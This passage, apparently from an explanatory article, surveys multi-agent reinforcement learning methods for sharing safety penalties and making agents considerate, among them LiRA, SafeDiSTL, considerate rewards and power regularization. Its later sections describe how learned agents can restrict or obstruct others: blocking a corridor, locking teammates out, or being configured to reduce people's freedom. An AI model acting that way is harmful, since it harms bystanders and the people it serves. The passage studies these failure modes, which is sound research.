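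One of the paper's small examples shows why this happens. With numbers added, the example has two machines that each want 5 kilowatts from a cable that can carry 6, so together they must give up 4. A machine that gives up x kilowatts loses x²/2 points. At equilibrium, each machine's share of the cut equals its share of the penalty.

| Machine 1's share | Cuts (machines 1 and 2) | Load on cable | Total loss | Total loss if machine 1's loss counts triple |
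|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 and 3 kW | 6 kW | 5 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 2 and 2 kW | 6 kW | 4 | 8 |
| 3/4 | 3 and 1 kW | 6 kW | 5 | 14 |

The cable is equally safe in every row. Someone who monitored only its load could not tell who had given up what.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find better shares. Neural networks also don't meet its conditions, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, so the case for using LiRA in practice depends on experiments.

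### Four tests of LiRA

The researchers compared LiRA with two baselines, one that gave every agent an equal share and one that learned a separate penalty weight for each agent. They trained each method from three random starting points, or six for the driving task. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for welfare.

| Task | Measure | Limit | Equal shares | Separate weights | LiRA |
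|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use, 3 buildings | Welfare (thousands) | – | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| | Excess electricity (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 | 28.44 | 28.73 |
| Inventory, 400 products | Welfare (millions) | – | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| | Cost of rejected orders (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 | 21.56 | 21.30 |
| Harvesting, 7 agents | Welfare | – | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
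| | Shared cost | 68 | 33.24 | 33.38 | 36.82 |
| Driving, 4 cars | Welfare | – | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| | Safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 | 1.337 | 0.890 |

LiRA had the highest average welfare in all four tasks. Its largest gain over equal shares, 29%, came in the driving task, which is also the clearest test of a safety objective. Its gain over separate weights in that task was about 5%. Welfare varied so much between the six runs that much of either gain could be due to chance.

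The other tasks say less about dividing a safety burden. In the harvesting task, every method used only about half of the permitted cost, so the limit was not forcing anyone to give anything up. In the inventory task, welfare improved by less than 1%, and all three methods exceeded the limit shown. (They all met a second limit.)

The energy task comes closest to the situation in the theorem, because welfare rose while the shared cost stayed just under its limit. Separate weights made no difference there because they started equal and all responded to the same district total, so they stayed equal.

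In one run, the researchers traced the gain to individual buildings. Two of the three were too cold, and LiRA assigned them 0.395 and 0.387 of the burden. They cooled less, which saved electricity and made them more comfortable. The third building tended to be too warm and received a share of 0.218. The burden fell mainly on buildings that benefited from it, so this conflict was unusually easy to resolve.

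The result also depended on LiRA's settings. Cao and colleagues tried six nearby settings in the energy task, varying how far ahead LiRA looked, how many copies it trained or how fast the shares changed. Three of the six gave lower welfare than equal shares, and all six exceeded the electricity limit on average.

### When the best total burdens one agent

In the run the researchers traced, the third building lost about 30 points of comfort while the other two gained about 4,900. That loss was tiny, but LiRA's objective would have allowed a far larger one as long as the other buildings gained more.

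*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with maximising total welfare through the example of a healthy person who could donate a kidney to a stranger. An agent that maximised total welfare might conclude that the donation should go ahead, because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. The paper proposes maximising the sum of the logarithms of everyone's rewards instead, which is called proportional fairness. A loss then counts for more when it falls on an agent that already has little.

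Suppose the two delivery robots meet ten times a day. Each starts with 50 points. Robot 1 loses five points when it waits, and robot 2 loses four.

| Who waits | Robot 1 keeps | Robot 2 keeps | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 2, every time | 50 | 10 | 60 | 500 |
| Robot 1 four times, robot 2 six times | 30 | 26 | 56 | 780 |

The first arrangement has the higher total, so maximising the total makes robot 2 always wait, because its time is worth slightly less. Maximising the sum of logarithms is equivalent to maximising the product, which favours the second arrangement. Its total is 4 points lower, but it doesn't leave one robot with almost nothing.

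LiRA can also give some agents' rewards more weight, but the researchers weighted them all equally in their tests. Another limitation is that LiRA's shares are the same in every situation. If the robots exchanged loads, the robot with the larger share would still face the heavier penalty, even though it now carried the urgent package.

### Charging agents for their influence

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides the penalty among agents according to how strongly each one's action affects the violation, whereas LiRA divides it according to how the division affects welfare. In *SafeDiSTL*'s main example, three robots push a large package past an obstacle. At one point, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward, and penalising all three equally can leave them deadlocked.

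SafeDiSTL uses a model of the robots' movements to calculate zᵢ, the size of the change in the violation when robot i's action changes slightly. Robot i then pays

cᵢ = N · Δc · zᵢ / Σⱼ zⱼ

where Δc is the amount by which the violation has just exceeded its previous worst level. If Δc is 0.3 and the three influences are 4, 1 and 1, the robots pay 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15. The average is still 0.3, so the team's total penalty doesn't change. As in LiRA, the overall weight depends only on the total violation.

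In tests with one obstacle, the robots delivered the package without touching the obstacle 35.6% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the better of two standard constrained methods. With three obstacles, the figures were only 3.5% and 2.2%. These tests used a safety objective in the strict sense.

So did a traffic test, which comes closer to suppression. Six outer districts sent vehicles through a shared centre, where a limit on the number of vehicles was meant to prevent gridlock. The agents could meet the limit by holding vehicles back in the outer districts. SafeDiSTL's agents completed 71.4% as many trips as agents that ignored the limit, while agents trained with the two standard methods completed 47.6% and 42.5%. All three methods nearly eliminated overloading, so dividing the penalty differently preserved many more trips for about the same safety. Zheng and colleagues reported how long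 vehicles spent in the centre, but not how long they waited to enter it.

An agent can influence a safety violation without being at fault. Suppose car A cuts in front of car B and the gap between them falls below a safe margin. Moving either car by a metre changes the gap by a metre, so they have equal influence and each receives half the penalty. B would receive half even if it was braking hard, because zᵢ measures the size of an agent's influence and not its direction. CARGO, by contrast, compares each car's action with a safer reference policy. LiRA would give B the larger share if that raised total welfare, for example because A was in more of a hurry. Neither LiRA nor SafeDiSTL accounts for which car had priority.

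Both methods also divide the penalty among agents that train together. Because a pedestrian is not one of those agents, a pedestrian has no share of the penalty and no reward counted in the team's total.

### Considerate rewards

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had proposed a way to include outsiders in 2021. In the simplest version, an agent finishes its task and leaves, and others then use the same place. The agent receives α₁r₁ at each step, where r₁ is its ordinary reward. At the end it also receives

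γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here s′ is the state the agent leaves the environment in, γ is the discount factor, and V(s′) is the reward others can expect from then on. The agent may not know what the others want, so the formula averages over several possible versions of V, each weighted by its probability P(V). The researchers call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients, and if α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else.

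This differs from the older side-effect penalties, which depended on what the agent itself could do later. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches in a kitchen test in the 2022 version. The first cook left traces of peanut. An agent that considered only its own future tasks cleaned up in one step, which was enough for its own needs, but a cook with an allergy could not then use the kitchen. The considerate agent took two steps to disinfect it. In another test, a tall agent that considered only its own future tasks put the salt on a high shelf, so the next, shorter cook needed an extra step.

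The 2021 version also tested two agents working at the same time. Each had to build a box, and both needed the same key to enter the factory. The first agent received its own reward plus α₂ times the second agent's.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Builds first, then returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
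| Above 1 | Lets the second agent build first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, which keeps the second from losing 90, so a weight just over 1/90 on the second agent's loss is enough to make the first return it. Raising the weight above 1 only moves an 8-point delay from one agent to the other. At a weight of exactly 1, the two arrangements score the same, as braking and forcing did in the two-car merge.

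These gridworld agents were building boxes and preparing food, so the experiments are indirect evidence about safety objectives. They do show that giving a small weight to others' losses can keep an agent from carelessly causing a large one.

### Preserving other agents' choices

The considerate reward requires some idea of what other people want. A different version rewards the agent for the number of things others can still do. In a test in the 2022 paper, an agent chose where to leave the key to a mail room. Five other agents might need the key later, but some of them could not enter every room where it could be left. When the reward put a low weight on the others' options, the agent left the key in the nearest room, which two of the five could enter. With a higher weight it chose a room open to four, and with the highest it took the key to a common area that all five could use.

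Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, removed the need for a list of tasks as well. They rewarded a helper agent according to how much choice another agent, the leader, had. The simplest measure of choice is the number of states the leader could reach within n steps. In one gridworld, a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. When the helper looked far enough ahead, it learned to stand there, and the leader could reach an apple on the other side. In a harder foraging game, the leader did about as well with this helper as with one trained directly on the leader's reward.

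### Limiting power over teammates

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, penalise power instead of rewarding choice. They define agent j's power over agent i as the most j could reduce i's expected reward by acting against i for one step. Agent i maximises its task reward minus λ times the power others have over it.

In a simple game, action X earns 3 points but leaves a player open to an attack that would reduce this to 0. Action Y earns 2 points whatever the other player does. X scores 3 − 3λ and Y scores 2, so a player prefers Y when λ is above 1/3.

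In another test, two simulated cooks could use a shared pot or walk farther to their own pots. Sharing was faster, but one cook could ruin the other's soup with a wrong ingredient. In a second version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion with a 100,000-point penalty.

| Version | Objective | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Task only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
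| Ordinary | With power penalty | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion | Task only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion | With power penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

The penalty reduced the cooks' task reward by about 10% in both versions. It is a safety objective because it limits the damage if a teammate fails or turns hostile. A cook that walks to a separate pot meets this objective by changing its own behavior.

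The penalty covers other agents' power over the learner, not the learner's power over them. If one cook could lock the other out of the kitchen, doing so would also lower the power score, because the excluded cook could no longer ruin anything. In the merge, A could reduce B's power over it by boxing B in. A designer who wanted to protect B would have to reverse the formula and penalize A for the harm it could do to B. Li and Dennis did not test this version.

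### Hard cases for these remedies

#### Unknown goals

A considerate agent can do harm if it is wrong about what other people want. An agent that preserves people's choices doesn't have to guess, but it can obstruct someone who wants to go where there are few choices. Franzmeyer and colleagues found this when they moved the apple to the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper that looked only a short way ahead, but gave enough weight to future rewards, stood at the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have had fewer places to go inside. A helper that looked further ahead stayed out of the way.

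A longer horizon did not help every method. An earlier method based on empowerment left the corridor open with a horizon of one step but blocked it with a horizon of three or twelve. In both cases, the objective was meant to give someone more options but removed the option they wanted.

#### Bystanders who want different things

Protecting one person can mean restricting another. In a gridworld from *Be Considerate*, Alice loses 20 points whenever someone walks through her garden, and the agent can build a fence at a loss of 50 points. If Alice's loss has a weight of 1, the agent walks round the garden. If the weight is 10, it also builds the fence, which forces Bob to take the longer route too. The agent gives Bob's time the same weight as its own, but his delay doesn't outweigh ten times Alice's loss.

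The result depends on how the agent combines others' interests. In another test, six agents want to play with the same doll. An agent that maximises the average reward leaves the doll near the majority, and one that protects the worst-off leaves it where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. An agent penalised only for making others worse off doesn't move the doll at all, because moving it would make one agent worse off. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) also suggests giving worse-off groups more weight and combining a group's interests by voting, but reports no new experiments.

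Heitzig and Potham propose a formula that limits how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss. If I_h is person h's power in bits, everyone's combined power at a given moment is

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ·I_h)

where a larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 2 bits each, so P is 1. If an assistant raises its user to 4 bits and lowers a bystander to 1, the sum of their power rises from 4 bits to 5, but P falls to 0.83. No finite gain for the user could bring P back to 1.

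An assistant trained on this objective would have a reason not to block a bystander's hallway, provided its designer had included the bystander among the people it counts. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves large-scale tests to a companion paper. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) cautiously judged that such an objective might be beneficial and safer than one based directly on utility.

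#### An agent that exploits consideration

In the *Be Considerate* experiments, the people and agents around the learner follow fixed policies, so they can't learn to take advantage of it the way some real drivers did with Waymos at four-way stops.

The objective in Xu and colleagues' paper makes it possible to calculate when a considerate agent becomes easy to exploit. An agent maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus α times the logarithm of the other's. Suppose two agents get 4 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 1 and the other gets 5. The paper's formula for the lowest α that sustains cooperation gives

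log(5/4) / log(4/1) ≈ 0.16

When α is above 0.16, a considerate agent does best by cooperating with a partner that cooperates. When α is above about 0.76, it does best by cooperating even with a partner that never does, so it gets 1 point while the partner gets 5. Between the two values, it cooperates only when it expects its partner to cooperate too. More consideration is therefore not always better, and the safe range of α depends on the payoffs.

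Dividing a penalty by its effect on welfare can also encourage owners to exaggerate their costs. LiRA's experiments did not test this, because the trainer already knew the rewards. If rival companies owned the two delivery robots and reported their own costs, each would have a reason to call every package urgent.

#### An agent whose options should shrink

Some options are worth removing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a deer eating the plants in a vegetable garden, which an agent that preserved every option would allow. They suggest giving a negative weight to options that lead to bad results, which would make a fence worth building. But they warn that someone could set the caring coefficients to make an agent deliberately reduce other people's wellbeing or freedom.

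An agent may restrict others even when its reward puts no negative weight on their freedom. In a game of tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues trained three helpers to assist a leader whom other agents were chasing, and rewarded them for how much choice the leader had. The helpers learned to block the pursuers, and the leader was caught less often than when the helpers trained on the leader's own reward. The reward had no term for the pursuers' freedom or for whether they deserved to lose it, though blocking may be the right response to a dangerous pursuer.

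Heitzig and Potham's formula counts everyone, so it can favour restraining an attacker. Suppose an attacker and a victim have 2 bits each, ξ is still 1, and the attack would leave the victim with none, which gives a P of −0.32. Restraining the attacker so that he keeps 1 bit gives a P of 0.42, so restraint scores better. But if the only way to stop him is to take away all his options, P is −0.32 again, the same as if the attack succeeded. A brief restraint can still score better, because the full objective also counts future power and the attacker would get his options back. If both people stood to lose the same power for the same length of time, the formula would score the two outcomes equally. One of its axioms requires treating everyone alike, so it can't give the attacker less weight for having started the attack.
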